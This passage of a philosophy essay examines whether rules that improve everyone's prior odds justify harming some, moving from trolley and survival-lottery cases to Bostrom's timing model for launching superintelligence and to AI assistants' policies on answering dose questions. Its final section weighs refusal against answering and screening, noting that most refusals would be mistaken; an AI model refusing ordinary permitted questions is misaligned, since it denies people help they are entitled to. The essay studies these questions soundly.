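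Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, agrees with Harris about killing but raises a practical objection. If I can get a healthier person's heart when mine fails, I have less reason to look after my own. To exclude careless patients, the scheme's administrators would have to decide how much sugar, smoking or dangerous sport disqualifies someone. Singer expects the community's health to get steadily worse, until the lottery takes more lives than it saves. On the figures above, organ failure would have to become five times as common before the lottery killed 500 people a year. But the lottery would raise some people's risk of death from the start. A careful resident with a 50-in-a-million risk of organ failure would face a 100-in-a-million risk of being drawn.

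The council's blood lottery has neither problem. The river infects careful and careless residents alike, and everyone's risk falls by a third, yet the lottery still seems wrong.

### Six workers who don't know their places

Benefit beforehand is more persuasive in the case of a runaway trolley. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985) made famous a version in which the trolley is heading for five track workmen, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Thomson compares the bystander with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs, though he came in only for a check-up and has refused to help. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (Nye 2014) cites a survey in which 90 percent of people thought it permissible to turn the trolley and 92 percent thought it wrong to take the organs.

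Kamm (2016) explains in *The Trolley Problem and Aggression* that Thomson's later book, *The Realm of Rights*, considers the trolley case from a time before the six workers know which track they will be on. At that time, it is in each worker's interest that somebody turn the trolley. If each is equally likely to be the one on the side track, each has a five-in-six risk of death if the trolley goes straight and a one-in-six risk if somebody turns it.

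None of the six track workers has agreed to anything. In the 1985 paper, Thomson rejects the idea that they accept this risk when they take the job. Nobody asks them to, and turning the trolley would be just as permissible if the six were young children.

The problem is that the same fractions apply to the surgeon case. If six people don't know which of them will be the healthy one, each has a five-in-six risk of death without the operation and a one-in-six risk with it. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, describes an epidemic that makes everyone unconscious and kills five people in six. On the second day doctors can test who will recover, and they can save five others by draining all of that person's blood. A policy of doing this raises everyone's chance of survival from one in six to five in six. The post accepts what seems to follow, which is that killing one innocent person to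 save five is always permissible, at least on consequentialist and contractualist grounds.

Anyone who would turn the trolley but not cut up the young man must point to a difference other than the odds. Pincione (2007), in *The Trolley Problem as a Problem for Libertarians*, explains why turning the trolley is permissible by appealing to both the advantage to all six people beforehand and the causal structure of the case.

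Kamm doubts that even this combination is enough. Suppose a trolley is about to kill eight people. A bystander can turn it toward one person, whom it will kill, or toward a road, which it will block. That road is the only one the bystander could take to save five other people from a separate danger. If the 14 people don't know who will be where, each has a one-in-14 risk of death under a policy of turning the trolley toward the one person, and a five-in-14 risk under a policy of blocking the road. Kamm nevertheless thinks the bystander should block the road, because we shouldn't kill someone merely to preserve our means of rescuing others. A reader who doesn't share that intuition can still accept Pincione's account.

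Thomson changed her mind about the bystander in 2008. She came to think that since the lone workman has no duty to give up his life for the five, a bystander may not make him give it up. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, replies that imposing a harm on someone is different from requiring him to volunteer for it. For instance, we may put a shield around the five even if we know that the trolley will bounce off it and kill somebody else.

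### Does the rule need the victim?

Thomson considers a simple test for whether an agent uses a person, which is whether the agent could still succeed if the victim vanished just beforehand. The bystander could still save the five, because an empty side track would do just as well, but the surgeon could not. The blood lottery would also fail without its victims, whereas the disinfectant would make the water just as clean if Ruth had moved away.

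The difference can matter in medical research, which sometimes endangers people who never enrolled. Suppose volunteers in a trial receive a live vaccine, and a few of their neighbours catch the weakened virus from them. These infections are a side effect that the researchers would rather avoid. In a second trial, the researchers are measuring how the virus spreads, so they rely on neighbours catching it. The neighbours may face the same risk in both trials and benefit equally from the results. But the second trial uses their infections, so its researchers need a stronger justification for not asking for their consent.

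This test has difficulty both with deaths that are needed to save the others and with deaths that aren't. Thomson imagines that the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would kill them anyway if the lone workman's heavy body didn't stop it. The bystander now needs the trolley to hit him, yet Thomson can't believe that an extra bit of track makes turning it wrong. She also discusses Philippa Foot's case of a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. Making the gas still seems wrong, even though the hospital doesn't need the sixth patient to save the five.

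Thomson argues that the bystander makes an existing threat endanger fewer people, and does nothing to the lone workman that would violate an important right of his even if the trolley missed him. Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley violates such a right whether or not the trolley hits him. The hospital creates a new danger.

Kamm draws the line in a slightly different place. In one of her cases nobody can turn the trolley, but the five are sitting on a giant turntable, and a bystander can swing them out of the trolley's path. Their arrival on the other side dislodges rocks that kill someone. Kamm thinks this is permissible even though the rocks are a new threat, because the death results from the five being safe. She thinks it would be wrong to stop the trolley with a bomb that also killed a passer-by, because the bomb itself would cause the death. She suggests that in the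 permissible cases one person takes the place of others as the victim, while in the forbidden ones that person is subordinated to them. She admits that her principle doesn't fit every case.

The disinfectant is a new poison that the council itself puts in the river, so both explanations seem to count against it. But it protects the same people it endangers, and nobody can tell that Ruth is the one it will harm. In the hospital case, the patient in the next room gains nothing from the gas, and the hospital knows exactly whom the fumes will kill. Benefit beforehand seems to matter most in cases like the disinfectant, where it can justify a dangerous side effect to people who also stood to gain from what caused it.

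Nye denies that harming people as a side effect is in itself morally different from harming them as a means. Nye turns the trolley case into the transplant case through eleven small changes and considers each as irrelevant as the colour of the victim's skin. Either both acts are permissible or both are wrong, and Nye leans towards thinking both are wrong. Someone who accepts this can still distinguish the disinfectant from the blood lottery, but only by the probabilities of harm at the time somebody acts. Nye thinks a driver who carefully checks the brakes acts permissibly even if they fail and someone dies, because the chance of that was so small. The disinfectant is a harder case because each resident's risk is tiny but somebody's death is almost certain.

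### Does the justification last until someone acts?

Frick answers Scanlon's worry about random medical experiments with the *decomposition test*, a check of whether each step of a process could be justified to everyone at the time someone takes it.

With vaccine 2, only the injection affects a child's chances. When the doctor gives it, the child has a 99.9 percent chance of full health, and if the child dies, nobody has to do anything further to cause the death. The blood lottery has two steps. First the council sets up the draw, which lowers everyone's risk of death from 30 in a million to 20 in a million. Then somebody has to kill the person whose number came up. If that person is Ruth, her risk of death is now 100 percent, and the council can't tell her that killing her is in her interest. A defender of benefit beforehand can therefore accept vaccine 2 and reject the lottery. The epidemic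 policy fails in the same way on the second day, when the doctors know whose blood they are about to drain.

The decomposition test doesn't determine what is permissible at the later step. If we compare only what people stand to lose, Ruth would lose her life, but so would each person the medicine could save. A tie-breaker that favours the larger group would then require the council to kill her. To avoid this, contractualists must add that Ruth has a stronger complaint about being killed for her blood than the others have about not being saved with it. Contractualism allows complaints about how a principle treats someone, but the test doesn't explain why Ruth's complaint should be stronger.

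An ambulance rule shows that the moment of action can matter even when the rule doesn't use anybody. Suppose the city tells ambulance drivers to keep going even when they will kill someone, because patients would die if they stopped. The rule saves ten residents in a million each year and kills two, so everyone's prospects improve. A driver with five dying patients turns into a narrow street, sees a man lying in the road, and has plenty of room to brake. The man's odds were good when the city adopted the rule, but the driver can't offer him those odds now. Nye thinks driving over one person to reach five who are drowning seems about as abhorrent as taking that person's organs. Kamm's principle seems to forbid it too, since the ambulance is only a means of saving the patients and kills the man directly.

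If the man had instead stepped out too late for the driver to stop, the city would have to justify only the speed at which ambulances travel. It could do that by appealing to the benefit to everyone, including him.

A council could try to pass Frick's decomposition test by removing the later choice. Suppose it fits every resident with an implant, and each year five implants, selected by chance, stop their owners' hearts and preserve the blood. Fitting the implants is the only harmful step anyone takes, and at that moment it lowers each resident's risk to 20 in a million. The test seems to permit this, yet the scheme uses people just as the lottery does. So we need to ask whether a rule's benefits depend on its victims, even when nobody has to choose a victim and then kill them.

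### Can the rule bind the person it picks?

A supporter of the lottery could answer Frick that rules are often worth having only if people can't opt out when the rules turn out badly for them. A homeowner whose house didn't burn down can't demand the insurance premium back. If everyone whose number came up could refuse, the blood lottery would stop working and each resident's risk would return to 30 in a million. So everyone has reason beforehand to want a rule that binds them later.

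Unlike the homeowner, the residents didn't sign a contract. Singer suggests removing this difference by making the survival lottery a voluntary society, with its risks and benefits limited to members. He finds it hard to see how killing the member whose number comes up would be unfair or violate that member's rights if the members joined knowing what the lottery involved.

Real agreement makes a difference. Someone who has enjoyed the society's protection for twenty years, and refuses when drawn, is letting the other members down, but that doesn't entitle them to hold the person down and operate. We let people back out of much smaller undertakings involving their bodies. A patient who has signed a consent form, for example, can still change their mind on the way to the operating theatre. The epidemic is a better case for Singer's proposal because, if people had signed up while they were well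 and then fallen unconscious, the doctors would at least not be overriding a refusal.

Even when killing someone is permissible, the victim may not have to accept it. Kamm thinks the lone workman may send the trolley back towards the five if he can. A rule that allowed this would worsen all six workers' odds beforehand, so she can't be basing his permission on what they would have wanted. By contrast, she thinks people who are drafted into the military ordinarily may not resist. That suggests a rule can sometimes oblige people to face danger. But a soldier usually has some chance of surviving, and the army doesn't need the soldier to die.

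A rule can also create claims that protect the victim. In another of Thomson's cases, a mayor has put picnic tables on an unused track and guaranteed that no trolley will ever be turned onto it. A convalescent is eating lunch there when a trolley heads for five workmen, and the mayor could save them by turning it onto the unused track. Thomson thinks the mayor plainly may not do so, although to her surprise some people disagreed. If she is right, a promise that the convalescent actually relied on outweighs the benefit of a policy that everyone would have had reason to want.

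### What to ask before someone acts

A judge who has found that a rule improves everyone's prospects should also ask whether the rule's benefits depend on harming the victims, whether anyone will know who the victims are when the harm is done, and whether the agent could still stop.

| | Does it need the victim? | Is the victim known by then? | Could the agent still stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinfecting the river | No | No | Not once she has drunk the water |
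| Turning the trolley | No | Yes | Yes |
| Driving over the man in the road | No | Yes | Yes |
| The blood lottery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The implants | Yes | No | No |

If the rule's benefit depends on people being killed, good odds beforehand are a poor defence, and the council should look for another way to get the benefit. If the agent knows who the victim is and could still stop, the defence has to rest on the facts at that moment. Neither the bystander nor the ambulance driver can simply tell the person about to die that the policy once gave them a better chance. Both can cite five lives against one, which is why the trolley case remains a puzzle.

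The answers can also change while a rule is in force. The waterworks adds disinfectant every day, and each dose is a new decision. Once a cheap test can show who would die of the reaction, the council has to answer these questions again.

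## Apply the test to launching superintelligence

The disinfectant kills a few residents and protects the rest, whereas launching superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could kill everyone alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that even a large risk of this could be worth taking for the sake of people living today. The argument surprised many readers because his earlier work did much to make human extinction a serious subject of study.

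Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to surgery for advanced heart disease. The patient is unlikely to die on any given day, but the risk adds up until the disease kills them. The operation might kill them at once or give them many healthy years. Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what we wanted might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette, because people can avoid the danger of roulette by not playing.

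### The 97 percent limit

Bostrom's simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. After a successful launch, everyone would have the yearly death risk of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which works out at roughly 1,400 years of life. If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

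This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to one third. In general, the limit is the years gained divided by the sum of the years gained and the years a person already had left.

Impatience also lowers the limit. Suppose people value each year of life 3 percent less for every year they must wait for it. By Bostrom's formula, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years now, and a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18, so the limit drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 72 percent.

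Caution also gives people a reason to refuse the gamble of launching superintelligence. Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying today, even though the average result is the same. Bostrom adds a moderate amount of caution to his later models and finds that it lengthens the best delay somewhat without changing the general pattern of results.

### Launching now, later or never

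The simple model compares launching now with never launching, but a later launch might be better than either. Bostrom's next model supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. If *t* is the delay, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, *p*₀ is today's risk and *r* is the rate at which it shrinks, a person's expected remaining years are

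(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first part is the number of years people can expect to live while they wait. The second is the product of the chance of living until the launch, the chance that the launch goes well, and the 1,400 years that follow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year, launching now gives 700 expected years and never launching gives 40. The best choice is to wait almost nine years, which gives 774 expected years, though the launch would still carry a 32 percent risk of killing everyone.

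Bostrom also distinguishes the time it takes to build the system from any pause before its release. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly at first and being ready to pause near the end, often for months or a few years, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

During the pause, developers could test the system. Bostrom models a decision-maker who thinks the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, developers test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. Testing raises expected utility as long as the people in charge are willing to act on a failure. Unlike the free test for Frick's vaccine, a test of whether a system will kill everyone doesn't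 set people's interests against each other, so developers can't cite such a conflict as a reason not to test.

A delay counts as a real alternative only if somebody can bring it about. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong, such as work moving to less careful countries or into secret military projects, or a short pause becoming permanent. These are good reasons to compare a launch with the pauses that governments and companies could realistically achieve, but they don't show that launching at once is better than all of those pauses.

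### Years left to live

Many people have far more or far fewer than the average 40 years left. If a successful launch adds 20 years, someone with 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 20/80, or 25 percent, while someone with 8 years left should accept up to 20/28, or about 71 percent. At any risk between those limits, launching now is a good bet only for the second person.

The table uses Bostrom's method with a 20-year gain and a launch risk that starts at 30 percent and falls each year by 5 percent of its previous value, reaching about 11 percent after 20 years. As in his model, each person's yearly chance of dying stays constant until the launch.

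| Years left without superintelligence | Expected years if nobody ever launches | If someone launches now | If someone launches in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 56 | 68.2 |
| 40 (the average) | 40 | 42 | 48.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 19.6 | 9.4 |

Launching now improves the average person's prospects but fails the everyone-benefits standard, because it lowers the life expectancy of the person with 60 years left by four years. Waiting 20 years passes that standard compared with never launching. But the person with 8 years left would do far better with a launch today, so no option is best for everyone, and the choice is competitive ex ante.

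If a successful launch would raise remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years, the conflict is much smaller. The highest acceptable risk is then about 96 percent for the person with 60 years left and over 99 percent for the person with 8, so at the same 30 percent risk, both gain from launching now instead of never. They still disagree about the date, because at that risk the older person's best date is today and the younger person's is about five years away.

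Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. People who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose and should generally want an earlier launch. He adds that giving priority to the worse off also moves the best date for society earlier. However, this depends on who counts as worse off. Someone with 8 years left has less time ahead, but may already have had 75 good years. Bostrom rejects the view that people gain little from living much beyond 70, which would favour the young and a longer delay. He thinks old age seems less worth having mainly because of illness and loss, which superintelligence might cure.

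In the table, if we launch now instead of waiting, the younger person loses about 12 expected years and the older person gains about 10. A contractualist who considered only the size of each loss would wait, but one who gave enough extra weight to having few years left would launch now.

Better medicine could reduce this conflict. Bostrom imagines that we become confident that we can slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. He thinks it might then make sense to wait 50 years, since no more people would die during that wait than during a delay of under ten years today. A government that asks the old to wait therefore has a strong reason to fund research on ageing.

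### When everyone lives or dies together

Ruth's brother could complain that his sister died so that others would be safer, but if a launch kills everybody, nobody has gained from anyone else's death. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument from full information therefore loses its force, because we would choose the launch if we knew it would go well and refuse it if we knew it would kill everyone. Reibetanz's view would also discount the risk of universal death, since nobody is certain to be killed.

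Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 percent of us, chosen at random, and let the rest live 1,400 years. Each person's expected years would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42, slightly more than 40, so the ex ante Pareto principle would require this launch if the only alternative were never launching. But if we would refuse to launch knowing who would die, then by the argument from full information we should also refuse before we know.

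This argument does not apply to a launch with a 97 percent risk of killing everyone, which gives each person the same 42 years. Yet many people would think that launch worse, because the other leaves about 250 million survivors who could have children and rebuild. Nobody would profit from the deaths it might cause, but that is a poor reason to prefer a launch that would probably kill everyone.

The argument also applies when the benefits are unevenly shared. Imagine two ways to launch, with the same risk of killing everyone. If the launch succeeds, the first gives each person 100 extra years, and the second gives 1,360 extra years to a randomly chosen tenth of humanity and nothing to the rest. The second has the higher average gain, 136 years, so it is better for each person beforehand. But whichever tenth was picked, the other nine tenths could object that everyone could have shared in the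 gains. A decision-maker who gives this objection enough weight should choose the first.

The group-by-group check is enough if we already know who will miss out. Suppose the new treatments reach only rich countries and the launch carries a 10 percent risk of killing everyone. Someone elsewhere with 40 years left can then expect only 36, and bears the risk for other people's benefit. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but leaves the question outside the scope of his paper. If the launch kills everyone, nobody can compensate the victims afterward, so people who stand to lose must either get help before the launch or have a reliable share of the benefits if it succeeds.

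These deaths would come about in a less troubling way than those in the blood lottery, because the benefits of superintelligence don't depend on killing anybody. But there may be no chance to stop after the launch, so the people in charge must be able to justify launching on the evidence they have at the time.

### What the calculation leaves out

People disagree widely about the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers answered a 2023 survey question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. Before an event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 percent, though people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. *Why do Experts Disagree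 on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because learning about the subject worries people or because worried people choose to learn about it.

Bostrom can reply that his models cover risks from 1 to 99 percent, and that all these averages fall below his 97 percent limit. That is a good reply if success brings 1,400 years of life and people don't discount the future. If success adds only 20 years, a 5 percent risk is acceptable for all three people in the table, but a 50 percent risk is acceptable only for the one with 8 years left. Even if everyone wanted a launch, their agreement might be spurious, like the agreement about Mongin's bridge.

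Another objection is that people care about more than how long and how well they live. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom guesses that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for a life of 1,000 years. He has no survey to show this, but plenty of parents would surely refuse to risk their children's lives. Bostrom answers that such concerns roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier launch for the sake of their parents and grandparents.

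That answer covers only people who are already alive. Suppose someone with 40 years left values humanity's survival as much as 140 extra years of her own life, and thinks humanity will survive without superintelligence. If a successful launch adds 20 years to her life, the highest risk she would accept falls from one third to 10 percent (20/200). She would then refuse a launch at a 20 percent risk, even though it would be in her narrow self-interest. If a successful launch instead left her with 1,400 years to live, her limit would still be about 88 percent, so someone who refuses even a 1 percent risk must value humanity's survival far more than this or be extremely cautious.

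Future people also have interests. Bostrom deliberately counts only existing people here and leaves future generations to later work. In 2003 he showed that if we count everyone who might ever live, even a very long delay can be worthwhile to make extinction less likely. People can spend little on their descendants and still care very much whether there are any, so a defender of counting only existing people doesn't settle the matter by pointing out that governments spend far more on today's citizens than on distant generations.

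Bostrom acknowledges these limits, writing that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Haggstrom thinks this caveat isn't enough, because policymakers may take the paper's conclusions as advice, and because Bostrom chose to publish this part of the analysis first.

### Who has refused?

Nobody can opt out of a launch the way a heart patient can decline an operation. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent". He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before a launch, but he doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, since that would amount to a ban. In Bostrom's defence, a delay also binds people who never agreed to it, including those who will die while they wait. That is a reason to let them take part in the decision, but it doesn't entitle a company to decide for them.

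Polls show what some people would say if asked. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent of US adults think AI is developing too fast, 27 percent think the pace is about right and 8 percent think it is too slow. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

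Support for a halt seems to depend on how pollsters ask. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, just under two thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. But when Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, likewise found that Americans wanted slower development but not a stop. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) comes closest to showing opposition to superintelligence itself, since the bill would also ban it.

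These are strong signs that most Americans don't want companies to rush. They are weaker evidence against ever launching, because someone who wants to slow down might welcome a safer launch in 20 years. Americans are also only about 4 percent of the world's population, and many of them may not have thought hard about the question. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that voters of both parties wanted the public to decide AI's future, but ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

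Some people have refused more formally. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups allege the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property. The suit shows that these groups object, but they can't refuse on behalf of humanity, and a court could decide the case without considering whether the public consents.

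These refusals aren't vetoes, just as Esther's letter about the disinfectant wasn't one. But a company can't defend a launch by saying these people would have agreed. The city council could at least overrule Esther after a fair vote, but nobody has held a vote on launching superintelligence.

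## Apply the test to an AI assistant's rules on answering and refusing

A pharmacist deciding whether to tell a customer what dose of a painkiller is dangerous can look at the customer and ask why they want to know. An AI assistant usually has only a typed message. Its training is also the same in every conversation, so once a developer has taught it to answer a type of question, it will answer nearly everyone who asks. If a million people ask about the dose this year, the developer has in effect adopted a rule for all of them, and a few may die because of it.

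### What the developers have written

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's guidance for its assistant Claude, that Claude's replies are "more like policies than individual choices" because people with different intentions send it the same message. They suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending that message. If it asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most of the senders are probably curious or want to avoid an accident, and anyone planning harm could easily find the answer online, so Claude can explain what not to mix. It should hesitate more over a request for step-by-step instructions.

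Whether Claude should help depends on the possible harms and benefits as well as on how many askers mean harm. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to hurt others. It may do other tasks even if most of the people asking mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. The weight of a harm depends, among other things, on how likely, severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are. Askell and colleagues add that refusing is never automatically safe, since people also lose something when Claude refuses.

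They also discuss medication thresholds. A general assistant should probably give the information, perhaps with a message about safety and mental health in case the user is vulnerable. If the business running the service has warned Claude that it may be talking with emotionally vulnerable people, Claude should probably decline.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in its Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganized the Spec around five values, including minimizing harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) warned that an assistant may get a dose wrong or follow a request for self-harm instructions, and both dangers bear on dose questions. It also promised ChatGPT's users easy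 access to trustworthy safety-critical information, as part of a set of principles that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found unchanged in the new version.

Neither developer defends its rules by claiming that everyone benefits. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid actions whose risks clearly outweigh their benefits, and an answer can meet that condition while leaving some people worse off. OpenAI's mission comes closer, which is for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) to benefit all of humanity. But *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this as the company's own goal, which its models should not pursue on their own initiative. A rule can also benefit humanity as a whole even though some people lose by it.

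### A million questions about a dose

Suppose a million people a year ask an assistant how much of a common medicine is too much. For 990,000 of them, a clear answer prevents accidents, such as taking two products that contain the same ingredient, and cuts their risk of death by 20 in a million. The other 10,000 are in a suicidal crisis, and the answer raises their risk by 1,000 in a million.

The developer could refuse everyone or answer everyone. It could also screen, which means answering unless the conversation shows signs of a crisis. Suppose screening catches 80 percent of the people in crisis and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the others. Compared with refusing everyone, the results are:

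| | Change in risk for someone not in crisis, per million | Average change for someone in crisis, per million | Deaths averted | Deaths caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | −20 | +1,000 | 19.8 | 10 |
| Screen | −19 | +200 | 18.8 | 2 |

Answering everyone prevents about ten more deaths than it causes. If nobody knew which group they were in, each person would have a 1 percent chance of being in crisis, and their risk of death would change by 0.99 × (−20) + 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.8 in a million. Everyone's risk would fall, so the rule would meet the everyone-benefits standard.

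But people in a suicidal crisis usually know it, just as the kidney patients knew about their disease. The developer also knows that some of the people asking are in crisis, but can't tell which ones. When we check that group separately, answering everyone fails the test, because each person in the group runs an extra risk of 1,000 in a million.

Answering everyone can also worsen the prospects of people who are well. Someone with a history of depression can't know whether they will be in crisis the next time they ask about a dose, but the chance may be far above 1 percent. Answering everyone improves a person's prospects only if that chance is below 20/1,020, or about 2 percent. With screening, the limit rises to 19/219, or nearly 9 percent.

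Compared with answering everyone, screening leads to about one more death among people who aren't in crisis and eight fewer among those who are. But people in crisis still do worse than if the assistant refused everyone, because screening misses a fifth of them. Screening therefore fails the everyone-benefits standard too. Refusing everyone also fails when compared with screening, because most people lose a useful answer, so the choice between the two is competitive ex ante.

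Ex ante contractualists seem committed to refusing everyone. Under screening, a person in crisis can complain of an extra risk of 200 in a million, more than ten times what anyone else loses through a refusal, and these contractualists don't add the smaller complaints together. Yet refusing everyone leads to 18.8 deaths, compared with 2 under screening. On the ex post view, the tie-breaker that favoured the disinfectant therefore favours screening too. This makes the ex post view more permissive than the ex ante view here, although it was stricter in Frick's vaccine case.

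A developer might also count risk over many years, just as a defender of air bags could point out that children grow up. Suppose the rule lasts 20 years and a woman is in crisis during one of them. Screening raises her risk by 200 in a million that year and lowers it by 19 in a million in each of the other 19 years, a total of 361, so she gains overall. Answering everyone would add 1,000 and take off only 380. This is probably the best argument for telling people in crisis that screening was in their interest. It doesn't help someone whose illness keeps coming back, because each year of crisis takes more than ten ordinary years to offset. It also excuses the developer only for cases it couldn't reasonably have caught. A company that could cheaply look for signs of crisis and chose not to would be like a council that ignored a cheap test.

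### The person's own decision

Unlike Ruth, who didn't choose to be poisoned, someone who asks about a dose in order to die is planning their own death. Askell and colleagues treat consent as relevant to how much a harm counts, and they want Claude to respect people's right to make dangerous choices about their own lives. That seems right for a climber who wants advice on a risky route. It is a much weaker reason to answer someone in a suicidal crisis, because the wish to die often passes and the person may later disown it. On Enoch's account, such a wish is more like the patient's fear of needles than the believer's faith, so what the person would agree to usually counts against answering. It could count in favor of answering if someone with a terminal illness has a settled wish to die, but an assistant can rarely tell a settled wish from a passing one from a single message.

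An assistant should limit how far it takes this reasoning. In the new Model Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI tells its models to help people reflect, but not to treat a prediction of what users might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". A developer can therefore defend refusing someone in crisis as protection, but shouldn't describe it as doing what that person asked for.

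The defence also changes once a person reveals what they intend to do. If a man writes that he will take the tablets tonight, the assistant is in much the same position as the ambulance driver who sees somebody lying in the road. The benefit to other people who ask is no reason to answer him, because the assistant can refuse him and still answer them.

### Can other help make up the loss?

An assistant can do more for a person in crisis than refuse. Askell and colleagues want Claude to refer people to emergency services, or give basic safety information, whenever a life is at risk, regardless of a business's instructions. Suppose this help lowers a person's risk by 300 in a million, and the assistant offers it to the 80 percent whose crisis it detects. Averaged over everyone in crisis, the help removes 240 in a million and screening adds 200, so their average risk is 40 in a million lower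 than if the assistant refused everyone and offered no help.

But the assistant could refuse everyone and still offer the help, which would leave the group 240 in a million better off. Screening still makes them worse off by the same 200 in a million. As with the rubbish burning on River Street, a benefit that people could have without the harmful rule can't justify that rule to them.

The help might depend on answering after all, because people might stop using an assistant that refused every question about medicines, and it couldn't then help them in a crisis. On these figures, refusing everyone would have to drive away five in six of the people in crisis for the two rules to be equally good for them. A smaller loss would be enough if those who left found the dose on a website that offered no help.

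A better answer might avoid most of the conflict. Many people who ask how much is too much want to know the safe daily limit, which products they shouldn't combine and whom to call after a mistake. The assistant could tell everyone these things and leave out the amount likely to kill. If that cut ordinary askers' risk of death by 18 in a million instead of 20, and didn't raise the risk for people in crisis, it would avert 17.8 deaths and cause none. That is one more life than screening saves on balance, and no group is worse off than if the assistant refused everyone. Askell and colleagues object to assistants that quietly give a watered-down answer, so the assistant should say that it has left something out.

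We need evidence to tell whether the partial answer adds no risk, since even a safe limit might help someone work out a dangerous amount. But a developer defending either of the other answering rules should first explain why it didn't choose the partial answer.

### What the evidence shows about users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations that contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was around 1.2 million people a week. The share is probably higher among people who ask about dangerous doses, and the estimate can't include people who hide their intent.

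If 0.15 percent of the people in the example were in crisis, answering everyone would avert about 20 deaths and cause 1.5. At 2 percent, the numbers of deaths averted and caused would be almost equal. But a person in crisis faces the same extra risk in both cases, so a lower share improves the total without improving the justification to that person.

The clearest evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues gave some of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder access to the chatbot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more among those who used it. This suggests an assistant could help people in distress, but the researchers monitored the conversations, and general assistants can't offer monitoring on the same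 scale. The trial was also far too small to measure deaths, because even an extra risk of 1,000 in a million would cause only about 0.2 deaths among 210 people.

Screening is difficult because many questions are neither clearly harmless nor clearly dangerous. For *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by how risky a direct answer would be, and McBain and colleagues put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 100 times. None of the three gave direct answers to the riskiest questions, but they didn't reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may do better.

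Screening well also means refusing many people who are not in crisis. With the figures above, the assistant would refuse 8,000 people in crisis and 49,500 others, so about six in seven refusals would be mistakes. Each mistake does little harm, but rude or accusing refusals would insult tens of thousands of people and might teach those in crisis to hide their distress.

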